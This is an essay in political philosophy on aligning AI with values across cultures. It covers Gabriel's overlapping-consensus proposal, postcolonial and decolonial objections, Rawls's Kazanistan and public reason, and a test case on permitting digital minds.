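In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea of agreement without shared grounds to the values of AI systems. Gabriel argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building it into powerful AI would impose one group's values on the rest.

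Gabriel proposed aligning AI with a global overlapping consensus, and suggested human rights as its content. He cited work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He proposed a global consensus because he saw limits to having AI follow the principles of whatever society it operates in. Some societies have oppressive practices, different societies' principles can conflict, and developers may be unable to make a global technology follow different principles in each country.

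He was cautious about how much this would achieve. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care would guide it more, but they have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system.

Gabriel considered existing codes of AI ethics as another source of agreement. A survey of 84 such documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagreed widely about what the principles meant. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

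Developers have since used human rights without waiting for such a consensus. In 2023, Anthropic published principles for training its Claude models, some of them based on the Universal Declaration. Representatives of the traditions whose agreement Gabriel wanted did not choose these principles. Gabriel and his colleagues have tested another of his proposals, that people choose principles for AI in a version of Rawls's original position. This made participants in their experiments more likely to choose a principle that favoured the worst-off.

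Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about agreement in *Positive Alignment*. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they reject "the naive assumption of global consensus". They would let communities customize their AI systems and spread oversight among many institutions. Developers could still rely on values that recur across cultures, such as physical safety and the ability to form relationships, but they admit that even these are not universal.

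It therefore recommends choosing values that at least "do not preclude" liberty and pluralism. Kazanistan's theologians would recognize this as a liberal premise and would have to decide whether their own tradition gave them a reason to accept it. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that any attempt to align AI starts from some cultural standpoint, and that many people will find the result less than ideal or even harmful.

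## Postcolonial and decolonial objections to a universal deliberation

An invitation to deliberate comes from some cultural standpoint, and postcolonial and decolonial critics think formerly colonized peoples have good reason to distrust the invitation. Postcolonial scholars, many of them influenced by Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), study how European empires described the peoples they ruled. Decolonial writers, most of them Latin American, begin with the conquest of the Americas and argue that its hierarchies of race and knowledge outlasted the empires.

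These critics make three claims:

- Powerful states have used universal values as instruments of rule.
- The terms of supposedly universal debates, including who counts as rational, come from one history.
- Humanity should not look for a single settlement, because many worlds can and should exist side by side.

Better safeguards could make a universal deliberation acceptable to someone who accepts only the claim about rule. But anyone who accepts the claim about many worlds would reject even a perfectly fair deliberation if its purpose were to settle how everyone should live. These claims were not originally about a global reflection, so applying them to one takes some reconstruction.

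### Universal values as instruments of rule

In 1885, the European powers that were dividing up Africa signed an act in Berlin promising to improve Africans' well-being and help end slavery. They also recognized King Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo, where his agents flogged villagers and took their families hostage to make them collect rubber. John Stuart Mill, who wrote one of the best-known defences of individual liberty, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought despotism was legitimate for "barbarians" if it improved them.

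Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-American legal scholar, argues in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001) that human rights campaigners still tell a colonial story. The savage is a non-Western government or the culture behind it, the victim is a powerless person, and the saviour is a Western government, a charity or the United Nations. People who tell this story rarely cast a Western state as the savage.

The history is hard to dispute, but it discredits the people who misused these values more than the values themselves. Enslaved people in Haiti and nationalists in India used the language of rights against their rulers. Mutua himself chaired the Kenya Human Rights Commission, and he wants people from many cultures to rebuild human rights together.

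A global reflection could repeat the story he describes. Peoples who rank low on Ord's measure of moral progress would be cast as the savages, their dissenters as the victims, and whoever owned the best AI systems as the saviours. The Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be a judge may need outside help, but it would still be worth asking what her helpers stood to gain.

Joseph Massad's *Islam in Liberalism* (2015) goes further. According to Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on the book, Massad argues that liberalism is a disguised form of Christianity, and that demanding that Muslims become liberal continues Christendom's attempt to convert the world. This may describe some Western governments, but it is unfair to An-Na'im, who has his own reasons for reading the Koran as he does.

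### Who gets to be reasonable

In 1550 and 1551, Spanish scholars met at Valladolid to debate whether Spain could justly wage war on the Indigenous peoples of the Americas to convert them. Bartolomé de las Casas defended the Indigenous peoples, but none of them took part. Enrique Dussel, an Argentine-Mexican philosopher who discusses the debate in *The Invention of the Americas* (1992), thinks modern Europeans came to see themselves as the bearers of reason partly by conquering others.

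Dussel debated discourse ethics for years with Karl-Otto Apel, who had developed it alongside Habermas. Dussel argued that every actual community of argument leaves people out without noticing, and that hungry people cannot take part as equals. Habermas could answer that his rules already admit everyone, but the participants are the ones who apply those rules, and they may not know whom they have left out.

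Walter Mignolo, an Argentine scholar at Duke University, describes in *The Darker Side of the Renaissance* (1995) how Spanish missionaries judged that peoples without alphabetic writing had no proper history. The Mexica had painted books and the Inca had knotted cords, but the missionaries did not count these as writing. A humanity-wide deliberation could make a similar mistake about what counts as reflection. Ord and MacAskill picture people weighing arguments, while a Benedictine or Zen monk might say that nobody understands how to live without years of practice. A convener who collected only arguments would record such a monk as having contributed little.

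It doesn't follow that the arguments are bad. An idea can begin in one place and be right everywhere, as with the Indian numerals that most of the world now uses. Mignolo's evidence gives people a reason to check whether a standard of rationality unfairly excludes someone, but they need some standard to check it by.

Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, an Indian literary theorist, asks in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) whether people with no access to power can make themselves understood. When the British banned the burning of Hindu widows in Bengal in 1829, they said they were saving the women, while Hindu defenders of the practice said the women wanted to die. Spivak found men speaking for the widows on both sides and almost nothing from the widows themselves.

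Her other example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a teenager who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for independence and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody would think she had killed herself over an illicit pregnancy, yet members of her family later put her death down to a love affair. Spivak argues that a person can go to great lengths to communicate and still fail because her listeners already have a story about her. Inviting everyone to a reflection would not solve this problem, but listeners could reduce it by checking their interpretation with a living speaker.

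### The story of European progress

Amy Allen, an American philosopher, makes a related argument about critical theory, the German tradition to which Habermas and Forst belong. In *The End of Progress* (2016), she distinguishes progress as a goal, which she accepts, from progress as a fact about how modern Europe developed. Habermas needs a standard for criticizing societies and finds it in a learning process that produced modern European institutions. But to call that process learning rather than change, he must already have a standard, and Allen thinks he takes it from those same institutions.

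Ord's measure of moral progress is open to the same objection, since it ranks societies by freedoms that his own society prizes. A defender could reply that people who suffer persecution tend to object to it wherever they live, so a decline in persecution is an improvement by more than just British standards. This reply seems right about persecution, but it is less clear that it applies to, say, the weakening of religious authority over family life.

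Allen remains committed to freedom and equality but gives up the claim that people who don't share that commitment are at an earlier stage of development. She could still argue with Kazanistan's scholars about women's rights, but she couldn't cite historical progress as proof that she is right. Forst doesn't rely on a story of progress either, though Allen objects that he replaces it with an account of practical reason that is just as European.

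### How Rawls came to invent a Muslim country

The history of Rawls's example shows how a philosopher can describe other people without meaning them harm. Murad Idris's *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (2020) traces the example through Rawls's drafts, notes and letters at Harvard. Rawls tried to write about international justice in 1975 but gave up. He later wrote the first version of *The Law of Peoples* in about two months for an Amnesty lecture, and kept revising it until 1998.

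Rawls had trouble naming the societies he wanted to tolerate. A file from the summer of 1992 has the heading "How to Deal with Trad Socs". The political scientist Michael Doyle suggested "civilized", following Mill, and said they would need to warn readers about Mill's "Victorian chauvinism". According to *The Kazanistan Papers* (Rahmouni 2025), an Arabic study of Idris's findings, Rawls decided that neither "traditional" nor "civilized" was neutral and preferred "hierarchical". John Mikhail, later a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out in 1995 that liberal societies are often hierarchical too.

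Islam first came up in the drafts as a problem about women. In 1993, Rawls told participants in a New York seminar that he meant to add something on women's rights, particularly in Muslim countries. Rawls took his idea of consultation from Hegel. In September 1994, the German philosopher Wilfried Hinsch sent him newspaper articles about Islam and democracy and noted that *shura*, the Islamic practice of consultation, resembled it. Idris finds the comparison ironic because Hegel had contrasted European political life with the despotism of the Orient.

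Rawls added Kazanistan only in March 1998, during the final revisions. On 3 March, Beitz, the cosmopolitan critic, sent him comments on two sections of the draft. Two days later, Rawls told another correspondent he worried that the last thing he wrote "may strike people as loony". On 8 March he replied to Beitz about Kazanistan, and the next day he wrote to Roy Mottahedeh, a historian of Islam at Harvard. Rahmouni reports that Rawls asked Mottahedeh for a real Muslim people, past or present, with Kazanistan's features, so he seems to have invented the country before he looked for an example.

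Rawls never explained the name. The philosopher Antoine Hatzenberger has guessed that it comes from Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan in Russia.

Rawls's files also held press reports about the rape of Muslim women in the Bosnian war and articles about the Afghan jihad. Rahmouni sees no clear link between this material and Kazanistan, which he describes as a country without a history, neighbours or foreign relations. In an earlier article, also called *The Kazanistan Papers* (2020), Idris considers the mismatch between the files and the example typical of how liberals deflect attention from empire.

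None of this refutes Rawls's argument, which depends only on the society being conceivable. An imaginary Catholic country would have worked just as well. Elsewhere in the book, Rawls cited An-Na'im and Leila Ahmed, a historian of women in Islam. Rahmouni acknowledges that Rawls was opposing people who thought Islam had no place in a modern world order.

Idris (2022) makes the better criticism in *Philosophy in Light of In the Shadow of Justice*, writing that the book reduced other disciplines to "data suppliers". Rawls chose the question and the form of the answer, and experts on Islam helped him fill it in. A global reflection would repeat this if philosophers or AI companies drew up the options and then asked Muslims how Islam might fit them.

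### Longtermism and the conscience of others

Philosophers outside postcolonial studies have made similar criticisms of longtermism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermists try to judge welfare from an abstract "point of view of the universe", from which they cannot see injustices that depend on a particular history, the kind that anti-racist and Indigenous movements protest against. Her main example is climate change, which already does the most harm to racialized and Indigenous groups. Ord treats even thirteen degrees of warming as a calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and Crary thinks this ranking makes present deaths look minor.

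She also thinks philosophers should dissolve the puzzles of population ethics rather than solve them, because the puzzles arise only for people who take the abstract standpoint. If she is right, the dispute between totalism and critical-level views does not belong on humanity's agenda. But this conclusion seems premature, because anyone who decides whether to fill a galaxy with people has to take some view about whether that would be good, even if they refuse to do the calculations. Abstraction can also expose injustice, as when Pogge asks what rich countries owe to poor ones.

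Crary's point about power is stronger. Longtermist foundations can decide what counts as good and spend large sums on it while answering to almost nobody. People whose land is flooding might put compensation at the top of the agenda, but they do not make the grants.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Eric Schliesser (2023) credits MacAskill with good intentions but says he and his movement presume to act as humanity's "(partial) legislator" without authority or consent. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values and hopes the values that guide the future will be open-minded and exploratory. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating people who are closed-minded and do not want to explore.

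Schliesser takes from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that being made to serve ends one finds repugnant is a very bad fate. A devout believer might be content to be left alone but outraged at belonging to a humanity that redesigns its own biology. Schliesser expects such indignation to lead to political resistance. MacAskill could fairly say that he is only making a proposal, but that defence would weaken if a movement began to build the proposed institutions.

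### Decolonial AI

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac brought decolonial theory to AI research in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind. The paper compares some practices of AI companies, such as testing systems in countries with weak legal protections, to colonial ones. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, which tested its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Britain and the United States. The paper also proposes "reverse tutelage", in which researchers at the centre learn from people at the margins.

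Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put some of this into practice. In 2018, it collected over 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days and used the recordings to train speech recognition. It keeps control of the data and licenses it only for uses that benefit Māori.

Later work turned to the values that developers train into AI systems. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney of IBM Research argues that developers who give one set of values to every user repeat the colonial practice of changing what subject peoples believe. He draws on a Hindu distinction between duties everyone shares and duties that depend on a person's situation. He would let communities adapt open models to their own values. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend something similar in *Positive Alignment*.

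This approach works when a community wants an assistant that shares its outlook. It cannot settle whether anyone may claim the Moon, since communities with different assistants would still share one Moon.

### Replies from Africa and India

Some of the sharpest replies come from philosophers from formerly colonized countries. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò supports decolonization in its original sense of making a colony self-governing, but he objects to the demand that Africans give up every idea and institution with a colonial past. He argues that calling ideas such as individual rights and government by consent Western overlooks how Africans took them up and made them their own, often against colonial officials who denied them both.

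This is a good answer to anyone who would excuse Africans from a debate about rights on the grounds that rights are foreign to them. It is less effective against Mutua, who wants Africans to help write the list of rights.

The Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan shows in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) how easily both sides treat a culture as uniform. British officials and Indian nationalists both regarded widow-burning as a central Hindu tradition, although most Hindu communities never practised it. She also notes that leaders often reject women's rights as Western while welcoming Western technology. Her argument applies to Mignolo too when he writes as if "the West" had one way of thinking.

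Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, denies that public reasoning is uniquely European. In *The Argumentative Indian* (2005), he describes how the Mughal emperor Akbar brought Muslims, Hindus, Christians, Jains and atheists together to debate in the late sixteenth century. Around the same time, in 1600, the Inquisition burned Giordano Bruno for heresy in Rome. Akbar's debates show that open argument between faiths is not a European invention, but they are weaker evidence of argument among equals, because Akbar chose the participants.

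Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) also helps with the claim about many worlds. Sen argues that people can agree that one situation is less unjust than another without agreeing on what a perfectly just world would be. People did not need to agree on a utopia to abolish slavery. A global deliberation could therefore compare options and rule out the worst, without looking for the one best future that Ord has in mind.

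The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu criticized colonial concepts more precisely than most decolonial writers and still defended universal ones. Some philosophers define a true statement as one that corresponds to a fact. In Akan, his first language, people use the same phrase, roughly "it is so", for both "it is true" and "it is a fact", so the definition amounts to saying that what is so is so. Wiredu concluded that part of the problem of how truth relates to fact belongs to English and similar languages rather than to humanity. He advised African philosophers to think problems through in their own languages and keep whatever still makes sense.

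But Wiredu explained the difference in English, and his readers can understand it. He thought such communication would be impossible unless human beings shared some ways of thinking. In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), he also argues that every society needs a rule of sympathetic impartiality, by which people consider others' interests as they would want others to consider theirs. His criticism of imported concepts is therefore a reason to deliberate more carefully and in more languages.

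### If there is no common deliberation

The Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico, called in 1996 for a world in which many worlds fit. Mignolo takes up this aim under the name of "pluriversality". The hardest reply to it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may let one government or company make an irreversible choice for everyone, such as claiming all the resources of space.
2. If it does, the other worlds will survive only as long as it lets them.
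3. Preventing this takes a rule that binds everyone who could make such a choice.
4. Either people agree on this rule or somebody imposes it.
5. So those who want many worlds have a reason to take part in at least one common deliberation.

The critics could reply that deliberation doesn't stop the powerful either. In 1840, about 540 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain, nearly all of them on a Māori text. In the English text, the chiefs gave up "sovereignty", but in the Māori text they granted only *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept their full chieftainship. Other leading chiefs refused to sign, but Britain still proclaimed sovereignty over the whole country.

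So neither signing nor refusing protected the chiefs. But the treaty gave later generations of Māori terms to which they could hold Britain's successors, and since 1975 a tribunal has heard their claims under it. Those claims would not have helped if the loss had been irreversible. People facing such a loss would need enforceable protection before they choose.

The reply therefore succeeds against a complete refusal to deliberate, but it supports much less than Ord wants. People could agree that nobody may close off the future for others, while leaving each world to decide which future is best. Even this is a universal rule, and a people whose religion commands it to convert the universe would have to accept limits. Mignolo seems prepared to accept this, since he calls pluriversality a universal project.

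### What the critics could accept

Indigenous peoples would probably want a right to refuse the deliberation's decisions. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires a people's "free, prior and informed consent" before a state may move them off their land. In a global reflection, a refusal would be worthless if the strongest party could still act, so it would have to prevent anyone from closing off options. But if any one of several thousand peoples could block a decision, humanity might never act, even to prevent a disaster. A narrower veto, covering only irreversible choices that affect a people's own way of life, would be easier to defend.

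They would also want power over the agenda. In *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, Yusheng Tan (2024) complains that Rawls's decent peoples may only accept or reject principles that liberal peoples have chosen. Under a fairer arrangement, Kazanistan or the Māori could ask everyone else to decide, for example, who should pay for past dispossession before anyone divides up the galaxies. Ord would put security first and reflection later, which could delay such questions until the distribution of power was already fixed.

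Finally, peoples would need to deliberate using their own concepts. Each could discuss a proposal in its own language before negotiating, and report which parts made no sense in that language. Translators would then have to explain the mismatch, as Wiredu did with truth, instead of picking the nearest English word. This would be slow, and a deep reflection of only a few years might not leave time for it.

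## Whether liberal public reason can bind peoples who reject liberalism

Peoples who think through a proposal in their own concepts will eventually have to defend their conclusions to peoples who do not share those concepts. Rawls's standard for such a defence is public reason, which has one version for the citizens of a democracy and a thinner one for peoples. He wanted both versions to produce terms that people could accept as binding despite disagreeing about God and the good life, but he did not claim that either would persuade everyone.

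### Legitimacy among citizens

The version of public reason for citizens rests on the *liberal principle of legitimacy*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes from *Political Liberalism*. By this principle, political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as free and equal", may reasonably be expected to endorse in light of ideals acceptable to their "common human reason".

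In a 1997 essay reprinted with *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls applies a similar test to particular laws. An official must sincerely believe that her reasons for a law are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them, not just understand them. Michael Servetus, whom the Genevan authorities burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as an equal.

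Liberal public reason restricts appeals to secular philosophies as well as to religion. A legislator may not defend a law solely by citing the Bible, or solely on the ground that it maximizes total welfare or that an autonomous life is the best kind.

The principle is addressed to citizens who already share a democracy. They hold ultimate political power together, and Rawls assumes that they enter their society by birth and leave it only by death, so they need some way to justify its laws to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for shared premises in a democracy's public political culture, including its constitution and the historic decisions of its courts. The premises he finds there are the ideas of freedom, equality and fair cooperation among citizens.

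A Canadian who rejects these ideas still lives under institutions that express them. A philosopher drawing on the public culture of Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent people, would start from different ideas, such as the idea that people are first of all members of groups with duties to each other. An argument that starts from Canadian premises may therefore be sound and still give a Kazanistani no reason to accept its conclusion. Rawls says that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

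### Public reason among peoples

Rawls therefore makes the Law of Peoples, with its eight principles, the content of public reason among peoples, and does not ask Kazanistan to reason like a democracy. He thinks leaders should use those principles to explain to other peoples what they are doing and why. Ordinary citizens should imagine that they hold office, ask which foreign policy they could defend by the principles, and reject candidates who ignore them.

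Peoples may appeal only to reasons that any member people could use, such as independence, security, treaty obligations, human rights and help for burdened societies. Kazanistan could object to a foreign military base near its border as a threat to its security, but not on the ground that the soldiers are unbelievers. A democracy could condemn slavery anywhere, but it could not ask for sanctions against Kazanistan on the ground that Kazanistanis lack an equal vote.

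Rawls rejects the charge that all this is merely Western. He argues that no people can dismiss equality with other peoples as a Western idea, because a people could hardly expect any other relation with them.

Wu's *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics* describes the opposing view of the British philosopher John Gray. Gray thinks liberal toleration worked among people who already shared an understanding of morality and religion, but cannot keep the peace among people who do not. He thinks they should instead seek a *modus vivendi*, terms of coexistence that nobody has to regard as the one right way to live.

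Rawls is more convincing than Gray about equality between peoples, since even a theocracy wants its neighbours to keep their treaties. Gray's doubts are more plausible about the conditions a society must meet to count as decent, because liberals wrote those conditions. But a modus vivendi that depended on a balance of power would be a risky basis for a global reflection, because advanced AI could destroy that balance within a few years and leave the strongest party with no reason to keep to the terms.

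### Three ways to be bound

Public reason can bind someone by limiting the reasons she may offer, by giving her a duty to accept the result, or by allowing others to enforce the result if she refuses. Each of these ways of binding her needs its own justification.

A decent people can accept limits on the reasons it gives other peoples. Kazanistan's officials can still cite the Koran to one another at home, and they benefit from the limits because a powerful democracy cannot simply tell them that its philosophy is correct. They could not accept such limits in domestic politics without becoming a different kind of people, because their idea of justice is part of a religious doctrine.

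A devout person who lives in a democracy has more to lose. Rawls softens the demand for public reasons. It does not apply in churches, universities or the press. Even officials have only a moral duty to meet it, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. A believer may also cite her religion, provided that she later gives public reasons. She could still complain that the burdens are unequal, because she may believe that leaving out her religion disobeys God, while a utilitarian who leaves out his philosophy only gives up an argument.

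Rawls suggests that liberals answer such a believer by *conjecture*, arguing from premises they think she holds while admitting that they do not share them. He cites An-Na'im's reading of the Koran as an example of how a religion might support a constitution. If she finds the reading unconvincing, Rawls has no further argument that starts from her beliefs.

An outlaw state has no principled reason to limit what it says, though it may do so when that serves its interests. Rawls thinks even such states are not completely indifferent to criticism they cannot easily dismiss as a Western prejudice.

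A duty to accept the result is harder to justify. Rawls thinks a law in a democracy can bind citizens who voted against it, provided everyone spoke and voted reasonably. Kazanistan does not share a democracy with the rest of the world. In this reconstruction it would have to honour treaties it had signed, but would not have to accept a majority vote of humanity on a question it had never agreed to put to a vote.

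Rawls asks the devout citizen to "give up forever" the hope of changing the constitution to make her religion supreme, and to accept the constitution even if her religion declines as a result. He argues that nothing else would fairly secure her liberty along with everyone else's. This argument will appeal to her if her faith is in the minority or might be one day, but not if she thinks false religions have no claim to liberty.

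The argument also weakens when the result is lock-in, because believers may then be accepting much worse terms than the ones Rawls describes. Under an ordinary constitution, a believer who cannot impose her religion can still try to convert her neighbours, and if she succeeds they will live differently and pass different laws. Under lock-in, she might be free to convert people but unable to change anything by doing so.

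An outlaw state can accept the result only while doing so serves its interests. Rawls says expansionist societies could endorse his principles only as a modus vivendi.

In this reconstruction, others could legitimately enforce an agreement against a decent people if that people had joined it. Kazanistan would want other signatories to keep a treaty on the use of space, so it could hardly object if they held it to the same treaty. Nobody could legitimately use force or sanctions to change its constitution.

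A democratic state may enforce legitimate law against a devout citizen. It justifies this to her as a free and equal citizen, even if she thinks of herself as God's servant first. She could fairly object that this justification relies on how the state would like her to see herself.

Rawls's hardest case is an imaginary society like the Aztecs', which threatens no other people but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He says its members should be made to realize that they cannot join a system of cooperation without honouring human rights, and that joining would benefit them. If they ignored sanctions and the abuses were egregious, he would permit intervention.

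The slaves have every reason to accept this argument, but the priests may believe that the sun will die without the sacrifices. Rawls does not need the priests' consent. He says human rights bind all societies "whether or not they are supported locally", and that the refusal to tolerate outlaw states follows from liberalism and decency. Few people would object to this, just as few think a kidnapper must agree with the law before the police may stop him. Rescuing the victims is justified to them and to other peoples, even if the priests disagree.

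### The circularity problem

The domestic theory, in which only reasonable people need to find the principles acceptable, is open to the following objection:

1. Political power is legitimate only if all reasonable people could accept the principles behind it.
2. Reasonable people are, among other things, willing to cooperate with others as free and equal.
3. People who reject freedom and equality are therefore not reasonable, and their objections do not count.
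4. So the basic liberal principles will pass the test no matter how many people reject them.

The test of public reason constrains liberals, who disagree about many things. It prevents Catholic liberals from establishing their church and utilitarian liberals from writing their philosophy into the constitution. But a liberal cannot tell Kazanistan's theologians that liberalism must be right because all reasonable people accept it, since the theologians could define reasonable people as those who accept revelation and make the same argument for their own view.

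Rawls openly acknowledges that he cannot prove his account of the reasonable is itself reasonable, but he says he does not need to. He thinks it is simply unreasonable to refuse to offer fair terms to other free and equal citizens. His international theory includes more peoples, because decent peoples do not have to accept liberal equality at home, but liberals still decide what counts as decent.

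Jonathan Quong, who wrote *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), accepts most of this description and denies that it is a problem. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he defines reasonable people as those who share the ideal of a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. He thinks public reason addresses these people. In his view, free institutions will always lead them to disagree about religion and the good life, and a liberal theory has to show that they could still justify their laws to each other, but it does not have to convert anyone else. He also thinks neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing.

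This is a consistent answer to a question about an ideal liberal society. It has a serious drawback when the decision covers all humanity, because most of the world's disagreements did not arise among people who already shared liberal ideals. The liberals in a global reflection could say that they had justified the outcome to one another, but not to Kazanistan, so they would need some other argument for enforcing it there.

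Charles Larmore, an American philosopher, argues in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999) that respect for persons requires us to be able to justify coercive rules to those who must live under them. People can think and act for reasons, and someone who makes others obey only by threatening them ignores this capacity and treats them merely as things to be moved. Larmore thinks this principle of respect is the moral reason for seeking agreement, and that its authority does not come from anyone's agreement.

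Larmore's view explains why liberals owe something to a devout person who is not a liberal, which Quong's does not. But it rests on a principle of respect for persons, which she may interpret differently. A theologian might think he shows a person the greatest respect by keeping her from damnation, even against her will. Because the principle concerns persons, it would not be enough for Kazanistan's government to accept a rule on behalf of everyone who lives there. Applying the principle worldwide would require liberals to justify the rule to billions of people, many of whom would reject the principle itself.

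Estlund's *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998) argues that any view of this kind has to specify whose acceptance counts, and that the specification must pass its own test. Suppose political principles had to be acceptable to all redheads and nobody else. That rule would itself have to be acceptable to all redheads, and many of them would reject it as absurd, so it would fail its own test. A group can qualify only if its members agree that acceptance by exactly that group is what matters.

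Groups other than liberals could also pass. If every religious scholar in Kazanistan believed that political principles needed the approval of the scholars and nobody else, this rule would not exclude itself either. Passing therefore cannot show that a group deserves its authority. Estlund concludes that political liberals must assert at least one claim as true, and not merely as acceptable to reasonable people, namely that the acceptance of reasonable people is what matters. He compares a theory without any such claim to a blimp hovering over the moral truth, and thinks it needs a single mooring. He kept the acceptability requirement in a later essay, *The Truth in Political Liberalism*. Robert Weston Siscoe and Alexander Schaefer argue instead that political liberals can remain non-committal about truth.

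Estlund's answer seems the best of the three for a global reflection, because it makes liberals defend their boundary instead of hiding it in a definition. But they then have to argue with the scholars about which boundary is correct, the kind of dispute public reason was supposed to keep out of politics. Ord wants humanity to look for moral truth anyway, so the reflection could include the question of who must be persuaded. Participants would still need a provisional rule while they discussed it, and whoever chose that rule would have an advantage. This is a strong reason not to let the rule settle anything irreversible.

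### A test case: digital minds

Suppose someone proposes that humanity permit the creation of digital minds, meaning computer programs that might be conscious and have interests. Rawls did not discuss digital minds, so any account of how his theories apply to the proposal is a reconstruction.

In a liberal society, supporters of creating digital minds could appeal to freedom of inquiry and to the benefits for citizens of every faith. Opponents could argue that a company that owned digital minds might be keeping slaves, or that a rich man could make a million copies of himself and give them all the vote. These are public reasons, unlike the claim that only God may create minds or the claim that a galaxy of happy programs would increase total welfare. Opponents also could not simply call digital minds unnatural. Rawls rejects similar philosophical arguments against homosexuality and asks instead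 whether a law would violate citizens' civil rights.

Both sides would still need to know whether a digital mind could be a citizen. Rawls holds that citizens can understand and act on principles of justice and can form their own view of what makes life worthwhile. A program might have both of these moral powers, or only seem to. Rawls also wanted a political conception of justice to answer nearly all fundamental questions without help from religion or philosophy, but it may not be able to answer this one without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that his theories could be extended to human dealings with animals but did not show how. Extending them to digital minds would be at least as difficult.

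The representatives of peoples would argue differently. Kazanistan could say that a neighbour with a billion digital engineers would threaten its security, and propose a treaty limiting their number. It could also cite Rawls's view that each people is responsible for its own numbers, and may not make up for failing to control them by conquest or by moving into another people's territory without consent. By analogy, a people that had filled its computers with new minds could not demand a larger share of space to house them.

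Without a treaty, each people would probably decide for itself, which would be unsatisfactory if the minds could suffer. Rawls counts freedom from slavery as a human right, but he assigns these rights to the members of a people, and peoples would disagree about whether a program could be a member. A democracy might accuse Kazanistan of slavery, and Kazanistan might reply that its programs were only machines.

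Religious participants could address the question directly. Muslim theologians might cite a saying of Muhammad that on the Day of Judgement God will order the makers of images to bring their images to life, and they will be unable to. Catholics might say that God creates each soul himself, so engineers cannot make one. A Buddhist might be more open to the possibility. In a 1987 conversation with scientists, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer. A Buddhist who accepts this possibility might still oppose the proposal out of compassion, because it would bring more beings into a life of suffering.

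All these people might agree to a temporary ban on creating digital minds, on the public ground that nobody knows whether such minds would suffer. The agreement would be real, but it could end if scientists showed that the minds felt no pain. Many liberals would then want to lift the ban, while a theologian who thought the creators were usurping God's role would not. The translation Habermas proposes would have kept only the part of the theologian's objection that liberals shared.

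Such a ban could still bind more people than a permission could. Kazanistan could join it by treaty, and a believer could support it for her own reasons. If an outlaw state threatened its neighbours with a digital army, the neighbours could appeal to self-defence. A ban would also be easier to reverse. Humanity could lift it after further study, but once it had created a trillion minds with rights, it could not undo this without killing them or waiting for them to die out. Supporters of permission could object that delay might prevent excellent lives, but that objection rests on a claim about what makes a future good, which neither form of Rawls's public reason offers a way to assess.

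## Human rights as a condition of entry

Before peoples can exchange public reasons, someone has to decide which of them may take part. Of Rawls's conditions for joining the Society of Peoples, respect for human rights seems easiest to reuse as an entry test for a global reflection, because a convener could list the rights and check them one by one. But Rawls kept his list short because he used it to determine when outsiders may interfere with a government.

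### What is on the list

Rawls names these human rights:

- *Life*: the means of subsistence, and security.
- *Liberty*: freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought.
- *Property*: the right to own personal property.
- *Formal equality*: the rule that similar cases receive similar treatment.

Rawls says these are "among" the human rights, and later adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. He thinks the right to life includes minimum economic security, which makes it more demanding than it looks. Formal equality is less demanding, because a court can satisfy it while giving daughters half of a son's inheritance, as long as it treats all daughters the same way.

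The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, has thirty articles. Rawls sorts some of them in a footnote:

| Articles | Examples | How Rawls classifies them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 18 | No torture, fair trials, freedom to leave a country, freedom of religion | Human rights proper |
| 1 | All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights | A liberal aspiration |
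| 22 and 23 | Social security, equal pay for equal work | Rights that presuppose particular institutions |
| 19 to 21 | Free expression, peaceful assembly, elections with equal votes | Not mentioned |

Free expression and equal political participation fall just outside the group of rights Rawls endorses. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration also gives everyone equal access to public service. Rawls could not have required equal access without excluding Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society, where only Muslims can hold high office.

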